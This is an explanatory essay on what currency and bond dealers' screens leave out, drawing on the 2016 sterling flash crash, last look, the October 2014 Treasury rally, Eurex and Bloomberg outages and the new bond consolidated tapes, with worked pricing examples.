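In the laboratory experiment in *Dividing the Pie*, five professional securities traders quoted prices for a single invented security. In each round, the experimenters told one of them its true value. They also varied how much information about quotes and trades the group received. In a real market, nobody knows the true value, so it is hard to tell whether a dealer who missed something should have seen it. The experimenters knew the value, so they could judge this. But because they varied the amount of information,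 the experiment can't isolate the effect of layout. To test layout alone, an experimenter would have to give every trader the same prices and quantities and change only where they appeared on the screen.

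## What do currency screens fail to show?

Much of today's currency trading never appears on dealers' screens. Dealers also see prices that they turn out to be unable to trade at, and they can misread a display even when every figure is correct. More data would help with the missing trades, but it could do little for a dealer who draws the wrong conclusion from accurate prices.

### Trades that stay inside the bank

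Suppose a bank's clients sell it 30 million euros in 15 minutes, while other clients buy 20 million from it. The bank can match the two groups of clients internally and sell only the remaining 10 million outside, which is cheaper than trading both amounts on an electronic broker and paying the spread each time. Dealers elsewhere then see a sale of 10 million euros, although the bank's clients have traded 50 million.

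In this example the bank has internalised 80 per cent of its clients' trades, which is close to what large dealers now report. *A More Electronic FX Market?*, an article in the trade publication The Full FX, compares the main trading centres using BIS data. In London and New York the share was about 85 per cent in 2025, up from 78 per cent in 2019. In Hong Kong and Singapore it was 80 per cent, up from around 73 per cent in 2022. The article describes these ratios as covering all products, but BIS labels its own chart of them as spot trading.

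Banks also move risk between their own offices. A Singapore desk that has bought dollars from a client can sell them to the same bank's London desk, and no outside dealer gets the chance to trade. *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* reports that spot currency trading within banking groups grew by 128 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while spot trading between dealers as a whole grew by 40 per cent.

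Much of the rest is bilateral, meaning a customer or another dealer gets a price directly from one bank. The same BIS analysis, published in December 2025, breaks down April 2025 turnover by how the parties dealt.

| How the parties dealt | Share of all turnover |
|---|---|
| By voice, directly with each other | 25% |
| By voice, through a broker | 13% |
| Electronically, directly with each other | 33% |
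| Electronically, on a venue that discloses names | 16% |
| Electronically, on an anonymous venue | 10% |
| Not classified | 3% |

Only the anonymous venues, which include EBS and the rival service that Reuters started, resemble the shared display that the Zurich dealers watched. Their share was 21 per cent in 2019, according to The Full FX, so it has halved in six years. The other 90 per cent is not all invisible, since a customer on a venue that discloses names can compare several banks' prices. But a dealer who is not a party to these trades usually sees neither the price nor the amount. (The 10 per cent is a share of all turnover and the 80 per cent a share of customers' trades only, so the two figures can't be added or subtracted.)

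A dealer who watches only the electronic broker can't tell a quiet 15 minutes from one in which clients traded billions in both directions. If purchases and sales balance, the price has no reason to move, but the dealer still misses information about how easily the market could absorb a large order. Unbalanced trades are harder to judge. A bank that has bought 200 million euros from one client may wait for other clients to buy them, so the sale may show up on the broker an hour later, in small pieces, or not at all.

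BIS considers this concealment largely beneficial. A client's trade moves the price less when other dealers can't see it, and banks can keep their quotes steadier. Even in the tariff turmoil of April 2025, trading on the main interdealer brokers rose only modestly. Dealers outside the trade, however, have less information on their screens about who is buying than the Zurich dealers had.

### Displayed prices that a dealer cannot get

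Order book displays can understate as well as overstate the amount for sale. Some venues let a trader show only part of an order. A bank with 50 million pounds to sell might display 5 million at a time, and show another 5 million each time someone buys the displayed amount. The hidden supply helps anyone who wants to buy pounds, but it can hurt a dealer who bought expecting the price to rise once the visible 5 million was sold.

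A screen can show a dealer a price that credit limits prevent them from taking. Either bank could fail before a trade settles, so banks limit how much they will have outstanding with each other. Suppose the best offer on an anonymous venue is 1.2600 dollars per pound, but it comes from a bank with which the dealer's own bank has no credit left. The dealer has to take the next offer, at 1.2601, and pays 1,000 dollars more for ten million pounds than a competitor with spare credit would. Contracts that run for months create larger exposures, and BIS reports that venues are still working out how to handle this risk when banks trade swaps or forwards (agreements to exchange currency at a later date) anonymously.

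Banks can also refuse a trade after a customer has accepted their price, a practice known as last look. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee, in which central banks and trading firms agree on standards for the market, defines it in its *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021) as a final opportunity to accept or reject a trade request against the quoted price. In the conversational dealing of the 1990s, a dealer could withdraw a quote only until the caller accepted it.

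Suppose a bank displays an offer of 1.2600 and a client clicks to buy ten million pounds. If the market rises to 1.2602 while the bank checks the request, the bank can reject the trade, and the client has to pay 2,000 dollars more elsewhere. If the market falls to 1.2598 instead, the bank can accept, and the client pays 2,000 dollars more than the new market price. A bank that always did this would gain when the price fell during the check and avoid a loss when it rose, at its clients' expense.

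Firms can have honest reasons for a check, since the price may be out of date by the time the request arrives or the client may have run out of credit. FX Markets' *GFXC confirms zero hold times in last look* distinguishes these checks from an extra wait, during which some firms watch the client's effect on the market. The committee says firms should not add this wait. LeapRate reports that, under the committee's code of good practice, firms also should not trade on information from the client's request while they are still deciding, although the code distinguishes certain arrangements in which a firm covers itself first and then completes the client's trade. GFXC wants firms to apply last look fairly and predictably. Even if they all do, a price subject to last look is somewhere between a dealable price and an indicative one, and the number on the screen looks the same in each case.

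### One order on four venues

Aggregators, which combine prices from many venues, can show dealers more liquidity than is available. According to BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), banks and trading firms typically post the same order on several venues at once and withdraw the copies as soon as somebody trades on one of them. Market participants call this a "liquidity mirage".

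In an invented example, Bank A wants to sell ten million pounds at 1.2600 and posts the whole amount on each of four venues. Two other banks each want to sell five million at the same price, and each posts its order on one venue. The figures are in millions of pounds.

| Venue | Bank A's offer | Other banks' offers | Displayed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Second | 10 | 0 | 10 |
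| Third | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum on the aggregator | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Actually for sale | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A dealer who needs 30 million pounds sees a total of 50 million offered at 1.2600 across several venues and expects no difficulty. After the dealer buys 20 million, the offers at that price are gone. If the next offer is at 1.2604, the last 10 million cost 4,000 dollars more than planned, and other firms may raise their prices in the meantime. Each venue displayed its own orders correctly, but the dealer's total counted some orders more than once. Because the orders are anonymous, the dealer has no sure way of spotting the duplicates.

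The dealer could try to take all four of Bank A's offers at the same time. Bank A would then sell 40 million pounds instead of the 10 million it intended, unless it used last look to reject three of the requests. Last look makes it safer for a bank to post copies of an order, which makes the displayed total less reliable.

It is unclear how much harm this does. *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* concludes that fears of "phantom liquidity" did not come true in April 2025. Spreads held up well even though prices were much more volatile than in the previous three months, and a given amount of trading moved prices less than it had at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. This is good evidence about the month as a whole, but the analysis compares typical spreads over whole months and measures the effect of trading from daily price changes. A failure that lasted ten minutes and then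 reversed, like sterling's in 2016, would barely affect either measure.

### Sterling after midnight

On 7 October 2016, shortly after midnight in London, the pound lost almost 9 per cent of its value against the dollar in about forty seconds. BIS reconstructed the event with the Bank of England, mainly from the records of Thomson Reuters Matching, an anonymous venue for dealers, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where traders buy and sell sterling futures. A dealer could have had both markets on screen.

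| London time | What the displays showed |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | The pound stands at 1.2600 dollars on Reuters |
| 00:07:11 | It has fallen to 1.2494, with spreads almost unchanged |
| 00:07:13 | The Financial Times publishes a story that the French president wants tough Brexit negotiations |
| 00:07:15 | The pound reaches 1.24; CME pauses trading for ten seconds; spreads on Reuters widen sharply |
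| 00:07:29 | The futures price reaches 1.2217, the lowest that CME allows, and can't go lower |
| 00:07:34 | The pound reaches 1.20, and bids for it run out on several venues |
| 00:07:41 | Someone sells pounds on Reuters at 1.1491 |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | Prices range between 1.20 and 1.22 |
| 00:09:29 | CME halts trading for two minutes |
| 00:11:29 | CME reopens with a lower limit, then pauses again for ten seconds at 00:11:57 |
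| About 00:20 | The pound settles roughly 2.2 per cent below where it started |

For the first eight seconds, the screens showed heavy selling in a market that was otherwise working. Traders exchanged 252 million pounds against dollars on Reuters, mostly by selling at whatever bids were waiting. The gap between the bid and the offer barely changed until 00:07:14. A dealer who relied on that gap for warning would have had about a second's notice.

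Then, for short periods, there were no bids on the screen at any price. New bids soon appeared, but for several minutes they were small and far below the offers, and at times the Reuters order book did not contain enough of them for a dealer to sell even five million pounds. With so few bids left, one participant's decision could move the price by several cents, so lower prices on the screen no longer reflected broad agreement among dealers about what a pound was worth.

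The futures display was misleading in a different way. Between 00:07:29 and 00:09:29 it could not show a price below 1.2217, while pounds for prompt delivery traded as low as 1.1491, a gap of more than seven cents between prices that normally stay close together. CME's figure was accurate, and a few people traded at it, but it reflected the exchange's rule rather than the state of the market.

Many firms' pricing programs use the futures price as an input. Like cautious human dealers, they widen their quotes when prices jump, and they stop quoting when losses reach a limit or their data look wrong. They also track one another's quotes, so when one stops quoting, the others become more likely to stop too. Firms that stopped stayed out for two to thirty minutes, and many needed a manager's permission to restart. It was early morning in Asia, where some banks had left sterling to less experienced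 staff with lower risk limits, and China was on holiday.

### The orders nobody could add up

The dealers' screens also omitted sales that would become necessary only if the pound fell. Clients had left stop-loss orders with their banks, and options dealers had to sell pounds as the rate fell to offset the risk of their contracts. Some of these contracts were probably barrier options, which take effect or lapse when the rate touches a set level, so reaching that level can suddenly change how much a dealer needs to sell.

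BIS used confidential data from twelve large dealers to estimate these potential sales at about 3.5 billion pounds, against dollars and euros combined, between the pound's highest and lowest points. Total trading on Reuters and CME in the ten minutes from 00:05 was just over 2 billion. The pressure to sell was greatest as the pound fell through 1.24, where prices began to jump in large steps, and levelled off close to where the pound stopped falling.

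The match is striking, but these are sales the banks might have had to make, and BIS doubts that they made them all. Each dealer knew only its own bank's share. Supervisors could add the shares together afterwards, but no screen showed the total that night. The Zurich dealers had described waiting orders as an independent reality outside the display, and here what lay outside it may have exceeded the visible trading on the two venues.

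Even after the event, nobody could say exactly how far the pound had fallen. The lowest price on Reuters implies a fall of 8.8 per cent, but other venues recorded lower prices, and Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, put the fall at nearly 10 per cent. Banks cancelled some trades and changed the price of others. The lowest price matters for certain contracts, but banks told the BIS that they did not feel able to agree on one for fear of breaking competition or conduct rules, an understandable worry after the chat-room fines of the previous two years.

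The cause of the first sales remains unknown. The pound had already been falling for ten seconds when the story about the French president came out, and other news websites had carried his remarks hours before. Early commentary blamed the story, and a dealer who saw the price fall and then looked at the news would have found that explanation convincing. People in the market suggested to BIS that somebody had typed too large an order, that somebody had deliberately pushed the price down at a quiet hour, or that small investors in Asia had sold, but none of them could offer firm evidence.

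BIS had limited means of finding out because its trading records didn't identify the parties, and each of the two venues normally handled only about 5 to 10 per cent of sterling trading. It also did not examine the conduct of individual banks. The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* mentions a Financial Times report that regulators had looked at the activity of a Citi trader in Japan, and quotes the bank's position that its trading operations had functioned appropriately in a thin market.

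It is also unclear how much CME's pause contributed. In *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, a Bank of England working paper, Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017) found that the later part of the fall was larger than the observed sales would predict. They suggest that this might support the idea that the pause made matters worse. The timing is consistent with that idea, since spreads on Reuters widened just as CME stopped. But the price had just dropped by two cents, which would have frightened off some dealers anyway, and BIS could not separate the two effects.

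Sterling's fall was similar to episodes that the BIS lists for the yen in 2011, the New Zealand dollar in 2015 and the South African rand in January 2016. All three happened at a quiet time for the currency. Stop-loss orders made the moves in the yen and the rand worse, and hedging of barrier options probably contributed to the rand's. At such times, a normal-looking spread is weak evidence that a dealer could sell a large amount, because it applies only to the next trade.

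### When agreement looks like confirmation

With better data, the sterling dealers could have seen more of the waiting orders, but better data would not have helped the share traders studied in *From dissonance to resonance* (Beunza and Stark, 2012). Those traders, at the merger desk of International Securities, read the prices correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from them, as did most of their rivals.

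The desk used the gap between the share prices of two companies planning to merge to calculate the chance that the merger would go through, as in the earlier example of companies A and B. Rival traders' bets largely determined that gap, so the result was also an estimate of how likely the rivals thought the merger was. The desk's traders compared it with their own estimate, and when the two differed, they checked for anything they had missed.

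Beunza and Stark watched this happen on 27 March 2003. A training company called Career Education had announced that it would buy a competitor, Whitman, and the desk saw few obstacles. The traders bid for 10,000 Whitman shares soon after trading opened. But the gap stood at 10 per cent, a sign that others might be worried, and by noon it had not narrowed. "Are we missing something?" the senior trader asked. His team searched a news database and found nothing new. They telephoned a broker at the exchange, who indicated that no other merger trader was active in the deal, so the price did not reflect their rivals' opinion. They set out to buy another 10,000 shares, and the merger went through that July.

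When the traders disagreed with the market, they became more careful, which took only a search and a telephone call. Agreement is more dangerous because many traders may have overlooked the same thing. They then see their shared mistake reflected in the price and become more confident. Beunza and Stark call this "resonance."

Their example is the planned merger of General Electric and Honeywell. American and European authorities had always coordinated their rulings, and the Europeans had never blocked a merger that the Americans had approved. In June 2001 the European Commission opposed this one. Honeywell's shares fell by more than 10 per cent, and merger traders lost a total of about 2.8 billion dollars.

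International Securities lost 6 million. The manager of the trading room told the researchers that everyone's database had lacked a field for "European regulatory denial". The price gap had been narrow, which meant rivals were confident too, so he had encouraged the senior trader to raise his position from 4 million to 6 million. If those figures refer to the amount at risk, the desk would have lost 4 million even without this reassurance, and resonance increased the loss by half.

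Simple arithmetic shows why the reassurance was so weak. Suppose each of five funds has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a serious obstacle. If they work independently and make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. A trader who finds that four rivals agree can then feel fairly safe. But if all five rely on the same precedent, they will all miss the obstacle or all notice it, so the chance that all five miss it is still one in five. The price is the same in both cases because it reflects the funds' conclusions but not how they reached them.

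The traders' purchases also affect the price. When a fund becomes more confident, it buys more of the target's shares, which narrows the gap and makes every other fund more confident. The senior trader called this "an interesting feedback loop". It resembles the loop that Knorr Cetina saw in currency trading, but here funds can contribute to the error without copying one another, even if each does its own research conscientiously.

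Beunza and Stark's evidence about the working method is strong, because they saw the traders check their estimates against the price. Their account of the failure is weaker, because they weren't present when the Honeywell deal collapsed. They reconstructed the desk's reasoning from later interviews with the trader and his manager, and the trader was agreeing with an explanation the researchers had suggested to him.

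For the other funds, Beunza and Stark rely mainly on the price and the press. In late February 2001, a burst of articles mentioned both Honeywell and Mario Monti, the European commissioner responsible, yet the gap hardly moved. They conclude that the funds overlooked the danger. The funds may instead have read the articles and judged a veto unlikely, which would be a different mistake. One hedge fund, Atticus, made a 10 per cent return by betting against the merger. Its strategy was to bet against mergers when other traders were most confident, so at least one firm did not treat agreement as confirmation.

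No one has counted the times when agreement was justified, either. A researcher looking for disasters would not be interested in a merger that went through as everyone expected. The evidence therefore shows how resonance can happen, but not whether traders would do better to ignore their rivals' prices.

All of this evidence comes from shares, so applying it to currencies is an inference. A merger happens or fails largely regardless of traders' bets, so its outcome can prove them all wrong on a particular day. No single day settles bets on an exchange rate in this way, and dealers who agree that the dollar will rise can push it up themselves for a while.

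The closest parallel in the currency market is the tariff shock of April 2025. Many foreign investors had not hedged their American holdings against a fall in the dollar, partly because the dollar had usually risen when American shares fell. That month both fell, and *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* describes a rush to sell dollars forward. Like the merger traders, these investors had relied on a precedent that failed for all of them at once. But hedging had also become expensive since 2022, which was reason enough to do less of it, and the paper contains no evidence that investors were reassured by one another's positions.

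Option dealers can do something closer to what the merger traders did, because an option's price implies an estimate of how much the currency will move. BIS notes that in the week before 7 October 2016, that estimate for sterling had risen only slightly from its lows after the referendum on leaving the European Union. Dealers who were nervous about the pound could all have found the same estimate reassuring, but whether any of them did is unknown. To find out, researchers would have to record dealers' own estimates before the dealers saw the option prices, then check whether those whose estimates matched the implied ones took larger positions.

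## Do bond dealers ever see their whole market on a screen?

A currency dealer can look up what a dollar costs in francs, but most bonds have no current price to look up. A bond's owner has to ask dealers what they would pay, and the dealers often have to work out an answer because nobody has traded the bond that day. Knorr Cetina developed her account of a market assembled on screens by watching currency dealers, and it fits bonds less well.

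### Where bonds have an order book

The most heavily traded government bonds trade most like currencies. American dealers trade the newest Treasury bonds among themselves mainly on electronic order books, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by the staff of five American authorities. Once the Treasury issues a new ten-year bond, trading in the previous one thins out, and dealers mostly trade it through brokers who work by voice. Customers trade one to one with a bank, by telephone or electronically. The order book a Treasury dealer sees therefore covers only part of the trading in a few of the government's bonds.

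The European market is more scattered. *Outages in sovereign bond markets*, a European Central Bank working paper by Kerssenfischer and Helmus, studies the government bonds of Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Hundreds of these bonds are outstanding at any time. The main order book for dealers is on the MTS platform, but only Italian bonds trade mostly there. Futures on the four countries' bonds, however, all trade in one order book at the Eurex exchange. Trading in German bond futures is about ten times as large as trading in the bonds themselves.

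Corporate bonds are harder still to follow. Hollingsworth and Liner (2015) point out in *The Bond Market* that most bonds do not trade on exchanges, so investors have less information about prices. Money and Banking's *Bond market liquidity* puts daily trading in corporate bonds before the 2008 financial crisis at 0.5 per cent of the amount outstanding. At that rate, trading an amount equal to the whole stock would take 200 trading days. This is an average, so if a few popular bonds trade every day, many others must trade far less often. Electronic platforms have made quotes more common. At the start of 2016, a dealer could find both a bid and an offer on screen nearly every day for over 1,700 company bonds, but a bond can have quotes without anyone trading it.

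### Pricing a bond that has not traded

A dealer usually prices such a bond through its yield. If a bond pays a coupon C once a year and repays 100 after n years, its yield y is the rate at which the discounted payments add up to its price P:

P = C/(1 + y) + C/(1 + y)² + … + (C + 100)/(1 + y)ⁿ

A higher yield means a lower price. The formula also works in reverse, so a dealer who can estimate the right yield can calculate a price.

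Suppose a company's bond pays 4 dollars a year, has exactly four years left, and has not traded for three weeks. The dealer has recent prices for the government's three-year and five-year bonds, and for two other bonds from the same company.

| | Three years | Four years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government yield | 3.0% | 3.2% (estimated) | 3.4% |
| Extra yield on the company's bonds | 1.0% | 1.2% (estimated) | 1.4% |
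| Company's yield | 4.0% | 4.4% (estimated) | 4.8% |

At a yield of 4.4 per cent, the four-year bond is worth $98.56 per $100 of face value. If the company's extra yield should be 1.25 per cent instead of 1.2, the price drops to $98.38, or about $8,900 less on $5 million. The dealer will also bid less if the bank already owns too much of the bond or expects to have trouble reselling it.

The government yields in the table are points on a yield curve, a chart of yields against the time left until repayment. This curve is the closest a bond dealer comes to seeing one government's whole market. It summarises dozens of bonds in one line, and a bond whose yield lies above the line looks cheap compared with bonds of similar maturity. But the line also runs through maturities at which nothing has traded, so the yield on an untraded four-year bond looks as well established as the yield on a heavily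 traded five-year one.

Some people also read the curve as a forecast. The Nation's *Financial Pop* describes it as a device for registering how money is feeling. Long-term yields partly reflect the interest rates investors expect in future, but they also fall when pension funds buy long bonds to match the pensions they owe. A dealer can use the curve to price the four-year bond without knowing which of these shaped it.

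Even a bond's yield depends on a convention. *Assembling an Economic Actor* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2006) describes four days of trading at a London hedge fund that specialised in the government bonds of countries such as Brazil, Turkey and the Philippines. A trader there asked his assistant for a tool to convert Turkish yields into prices. The assistant used the standard formula, and the trader saw at once that it was wrong, because the Turkish market quoted a simple yield, which is the yearly coupon as a percentage of the price.

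By that convention, the company bond above yields 4.06 per cent. A dealer who mistook this for a standard yield would calculate a price of 99.78 and overpay by about 61,000 dollars on five million.

Hardie and MacKenzie argue that yield helps to create a global bond market, because traders everywhere can use it to compare a bond with US Treasuries. The fund therefore paid close attention to the United States. One partner estimated that international factors, mostly American, accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the fund's decisions. The traders had a common way of comparing prices, even though many of the bonds had no shared price on a screen.

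### Five dealers and one request

The hedge fund's trader had several screens full of news and prices, but to trade he telephoned a salesperson at an investment bank and asked for "a level on Brazil 14s – one four". He wanted a price for Brazil's dollar bonds due in 2014, and he spelled out the digits because bonds due in 2040 were also popular. He then asked what the bank would bid for five million.

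Hardie and MacKenzie agree with Knorr Cetina and Bruegger that the screens helped make the market as well as show it. But the price at which this trader could deal did not exist until someone at the bank answered him.

Electronic requests for quote speed up this kind of call and let a client make several at once. Suppose a fund wants to sell five million dollars of the four-year company bond and sends a request to five dealers. They bid 98.45, 98.40, 98.38, 98.30 and 98.10. The fund sells to Dealer A at 98.45 and receives 4,922,500 dollars, 2,500 more than Dealer B would have paid. Assume each dealer learns from the platform only whether it won.

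| Who | What they know after the trade |
|---|---|
| The client | All five bids |
| Dealer A, the winner | Its own bid, and that nobody bid more |
| Dealers B to E | Their own bids, and that a rival has probably just bought five million |
| Everyone else | Nothing |

The client sees the most, but only for one bond at one moment. Dealer B cannot tell whether it missed the trade by 0.05 or by 0.50. A miss of 0.05 would mean its estimate was fine, but a miss of 0.50 could mean it had misjudged the bond. A platform that showed B it had come second would remove much of this doubt.

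Dealer A has won the trade but has reason to worry, because the dealer who most overestimates a bond is the most likely to win it. Suppose none of the five dealers knows the bond's resale price, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.20 too low to 0.20 too high. If the estimates are independent, the highest will be too high by 0.13 on average, or about 6,700 dollars on five million. Dealers who understand this risk bid less than they think the bond is worth.

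Winning also leaves A with bonds to sell, and four of its most likely buyers know it. B might bid only 98.25 if A offered the bonds the next morning. A client who asks more dealers has a better chance of finding one who really wants the bond, but also alerts more of the winner's potential buyers, which gives every dealer a reason to bid lower. A currency dealer faces the same problem when a fund splits a large purchase among five banks, but it can buy back the currency it sold within seconds on the electronic broker, while A may have to hold its bonds for days.

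This kind of trading is closer to a network than to a scopic system by Knorr Cetina and Preda's standard. Requests and bids appear on screens, but the client chooses which dealers see the request, and each dealer sees only its own bid. A dealer that clients never ask for a bid learns very little about the prices at which these bonds trade.

### Messages that tell a trader where to look

Traders at the hedge fund filled some of the gaps with e-mails from banks, which usually went to many recipients. Most of the information in these e-mails was already on the traders' screens, but the e-mails were useful because they drew attention to particular items and suggested how to interpret them.

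Early on 5 January 2005, emerging-market bonds were falling because newly published minutes suggested that the US central bank would raise interest rates further. Philippine bonds had held up. At 8.22 one sender predicted that they would fall further, and at 8.24 another wrote that they were "just on fire". At 8.30 the trader decided that they were about to fall and sold five million dollars' worth, which the fund did not own, to the second sender's bank.

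Senders often hold the bonds they praise, a practice traders call talking their book. The fund's trader thought he could usually spot this by comparing what different people wrote. He also spread ideas himself. When a colleague noticed that two Brazilian bonds seemed mispriced relative to each other, the trader had his assistant put their recent prices in a spreadsheet. After making the trades, he telephoned a contact at a bank and sent him the spreadsheet. If others made the same trades, the mispricing was less likely to grow and leave the fund with a loss.

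Anyone with the right data service could have found both Brazilian prices, but they became an opportunity only once somebody compared them, and people shared that opportunity by telephone and e-mail. Like Mitchel Abolafia's and Zaloom's earlier ethnographies of traders, Hardie and MacKenzie's study relies on watching people at work, but it covers only four days at a five-person fund. The fund was also a client of the dealers, so the study is better evidence of what dealers told their customers than of what dealers knew.

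### Twelve minutes in October 2014

Treasury dealers have some of the best displays in the bond market, and those displays were working on 15 October 2014. At 8.30 a.m. in New York that day, the government published slightly disappointing retail sales figures. Staff at the U.S. Treasury and the other authorities calculated that a surprise of this size would normally lower the ten-year yield by 0.02 percentage points. The yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. Then, with no further news, it dropped from 2.02 per cent to 1.86 per cent between 9.33 and 9.39, and climbed back to 1.99 per cent by 9.45. A drop of 0.16 points raises the price of a ten-year bond by roughly $1.40 per $100.

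Some of the usual warning signs were missing. Trading never stopped, volumes were six to ten times their normal level, and the price did not skip any levels as it rose and fell. The gap between the best bid and offer in the futures market averaged 1.2 ticks that day, compared with about 1.05 on calm days.

But between 9.30 and 9.45, the amount of the ten-year bond bid for and offered was about a fifth of what was usual for that time of day. A dealer who wanted to trade 100 million dollars' worth, a large but not unusual amount, would have had to accept prices far from the best one. For short periods, the banks' dealers offered few bonds or none on the interdealer platforms. Most of the remaining orders came from trading firms that used computer programs. These firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but cut the amounts they were willing to trade.

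The futures order book was also incomplete by design. Subscribers could see only the ten best prices on each side, and between 50 and 90 per cent of all waiting orders lay beyond them. At about 9.39, the rising price brought into view some large orders to sell 30-year futures that had been there for some time, and the price began to fall. Most of these orders never traded, because the price turned before it reached them.

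If the orders caused the reversal, it was because traders saw them. The timing fits, but this is a single case, and the buyers may have finished buying at that moment. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether the market turned more often when large orders came into view at the tenth price than when none did.

The cancellation of hidden orders may have affected trading more directly. Near the start of the twelve minutes, a few firms that did little trading that day cancelled a very large number of futures orders outside the range other traders could see. The messages briefly slowed the exchange's computer, so other traders' orders took longer to arrive. The staff doubted that the cancellations moved the price directly, though some trading programs measure such delays and adjust to them.

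The investigators could see much more than any dealer. They had order and trade records that identified the firms on the main electronic platforms and the futures exchange, along with data from sixteen other days for comparison. They still found no single cause. Part of the explanation may lie in what their data left out, which included trades between dealers and customers, interest-rate swaps and options, or there may have been no single cause. Ordinary investors could see even less than dealers, because no rule at the time required anyone to report Treasury trades to the public as they happened.

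### When the futures screen went dark

Technical failures test more directly how much bond dealers depend on particular screens, because their causes are unrelated to the bonds. Faulty software stopped futures trading at Eurex for several hours on 14 April and 1 July 2020. Kerssenfischer and Helmus compared the bond market during those hours with the periods just before and after, and with the same weekdays a week earlier and later.

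Firm prices for German bonds on MTS disappeared almost completely, as did most of those for French and Spanish bonds. Italian bonds were least affected, although the quantities on display still fell by more than half. Indicative prices from Bloomberg, Refinitiv and TP ICAP stopped keeping up with the market. The companies don't disclose how they calculate these prices, but the failures show that the calculations depend heavily on futures prices. On an ordinary day, a bond's computed price can therefore move all morning without anyone trading the bond, because the futures price is moving.

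The yields of German bonds normally lie close to a smooth curve. During the failures, trades were well off the curve, with errors at least as large as those at the height of the Covid-19 turmoil in March 2020. The errors were largest for small trades in short-dated bonds.

When dealers lost the futures market, they lost both a price to look at and a place to hedge. Kerssenfischer and Helmus think the hedge mattered more. Dealers traded less, but mostly at prices that fitted the curve, which suggests they still knew what the bonds were worth. Clients who could not find a dealer traded directly with each other, often at poor prices. Kerssenfischer and Helmus's interpretation is reasonable, but dealers may have agreed only to trades they felt sure of, in which case the good prices reflect their caution as much as their knowledge.

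When other screens failed, the effects were much smaller.

| Date | What failed | What happened to futures trading |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2010 | MTS opened about two and a half hours late | Almost nothing |
| 17 April 2015 | Bloomberg terminals, for about two hours | Volume fell, but trading costs barely changed |
| 11 January 2019 | BrokerTec, a major US Treasury platform, for about two hours | Volume fell, but trading costs barely changed |

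Kerssenfischer and Helmus conclude that prices form mainly in futures and pass from there to bonds. This suggests revising Knorr Cetina's theory for European government bonds. Dealers do share a display that helps to make their market, but it shows a handful of futures, from which they infer the prices of hundreds of bonds. Dealers also compare corporate bond yields with those of government bonds, but they cannot tell from a future on German government debt whether a particular company is in trouble.

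### Two mornings without Bloomberg

Bond dealers do more of their work on the Bloomberg terminal than on any single order book. On 17 April 2015, terminals failed around the world at about 8.30 a.m. in London, and most were working again by 10.45, according to the Greek financial site Euro2day. An analyst quoted in CTV News' *Bloomberg says internal network issue likely caused terminal outage* thought most trading firms also had Reuters terminals as backups. The outage probably disrupted bond markets most, since Bloomberg had a big lead over Reuters there.

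On 17 April 2015, the British government had to interrupt a sale of £3 billion of short-term debt. The UK Debt Management Office cancelled the bids investors had already submitted and invited new ones between 12.30 and 2.30 p.m. (*UK Treasury Bill tender rescheduled for this afternoon, 17 April 2015*, 2015).

Some users missed the chat most. Business Insider (2015) quotes a banker in Hong Kong who valued it above the terminal's data and trading functions. Dealers also ask for prices by chat, so losing it could stop a trade even when both sides still had prices from elsewhere.

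Trouble continued after the terminals came back. Sharecast's *Bloomberg blackout hits markets, BoE stands ready after Gilts setback* (2015) cites a Citigroup note describing how benchmark indices fell into a "bid vacuum" within about half an hour of the repair. The outage explains at most part of the fall, since the note's writer expected a weak day anyway and prices fell when dealers' screens were working again.

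Bloomberg terminals failed again on 21 May 2025. Britain gave investors an extra 90 minutes to bid for a government bond, and the European Union postponed the deadline for a sale of bills by an hour. Bloomberg Law's *Europe Debt Sales Proceed With Delays After Bloomberg Outage* (2025) reports solid demand at both sales. Portugal and Sweden also delayed sales. The Swedish debt office took bids through Bloomberg's auction system, according to NDTV's *Bloomberg terminal outage disrupts bond sales across Europe*, so bidders there could neither see the market nor submit bids through that system.

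The Bloomberg Terminal outage affected some desks more than others. One London fund manager, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), had been told not to trade at all. Eric Boess, head of trading at Allianz Global Investors, said in The DESK's *Bloomberg Terminal outage* (2025) that his firm's backup plans had worked smoothly, but that it was a quiet day and the same failure in a busy market could be a real problem. Another trader believed that banks were still sending prices to MarketAxess and Tradeweb, two rival platforms.

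Both morning failures delayed government borrowing by hours but did not prevent it. Governments can move a deadline when everyone has the same problem, but a dealer holding a falling bond cannot. The failures show that bond markets can get through a short outage in fairly calm conditions, but neither happened during a panic, when dealers would most need to reach one another.

### One feed for finished trades

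Regulators are now trying to give European bond investors a more complete record of trades through consolidated tapes, which collect trade reports from many venues and dealers and publish them in one feed. Britain's bond tape started on 22 June 2026, according to The TRADE's *Ediphy unveils £2,500-a-year service for aggregated UK, EU and US bond tape*. The EU's regulator, ESMA, has chosen fairCT to run the EU tape but was still considering its authorisation after the British launch. The target for the EU launch is late 2026 or early 2027, according to Financial News's *EU bond tape might not launch until 2027*.

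The tapes should be much cheaper than a terminal. Ediphy, the firm behind fairCT, is selling a combined feed of British, EU and American data for £2,500 a year, while The DESK reports that a Bloomberg terminal costs $24,000 to $27,000. A terminal does far more, but a small investor who only wants to check a dealer's price may not need its other features.

A bond tape shows prices and amounts after a trade. A bond dealer will not find other dealers' bids on it and cannot trade on it, so in this respect it is closer to the old stock ticker than to the electronic broker. The tape for shares and exchange-traded funds, which ESMA (2026) authorised on 27 July, will also include information from before trades.

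Many small trades should appear within minutes. British and EU rules allow large trades and trades in hard-to-sell bonds to be published later, sometimes weeks later. The delay is meant to give a dealer who has taken on a large position time to resell it.

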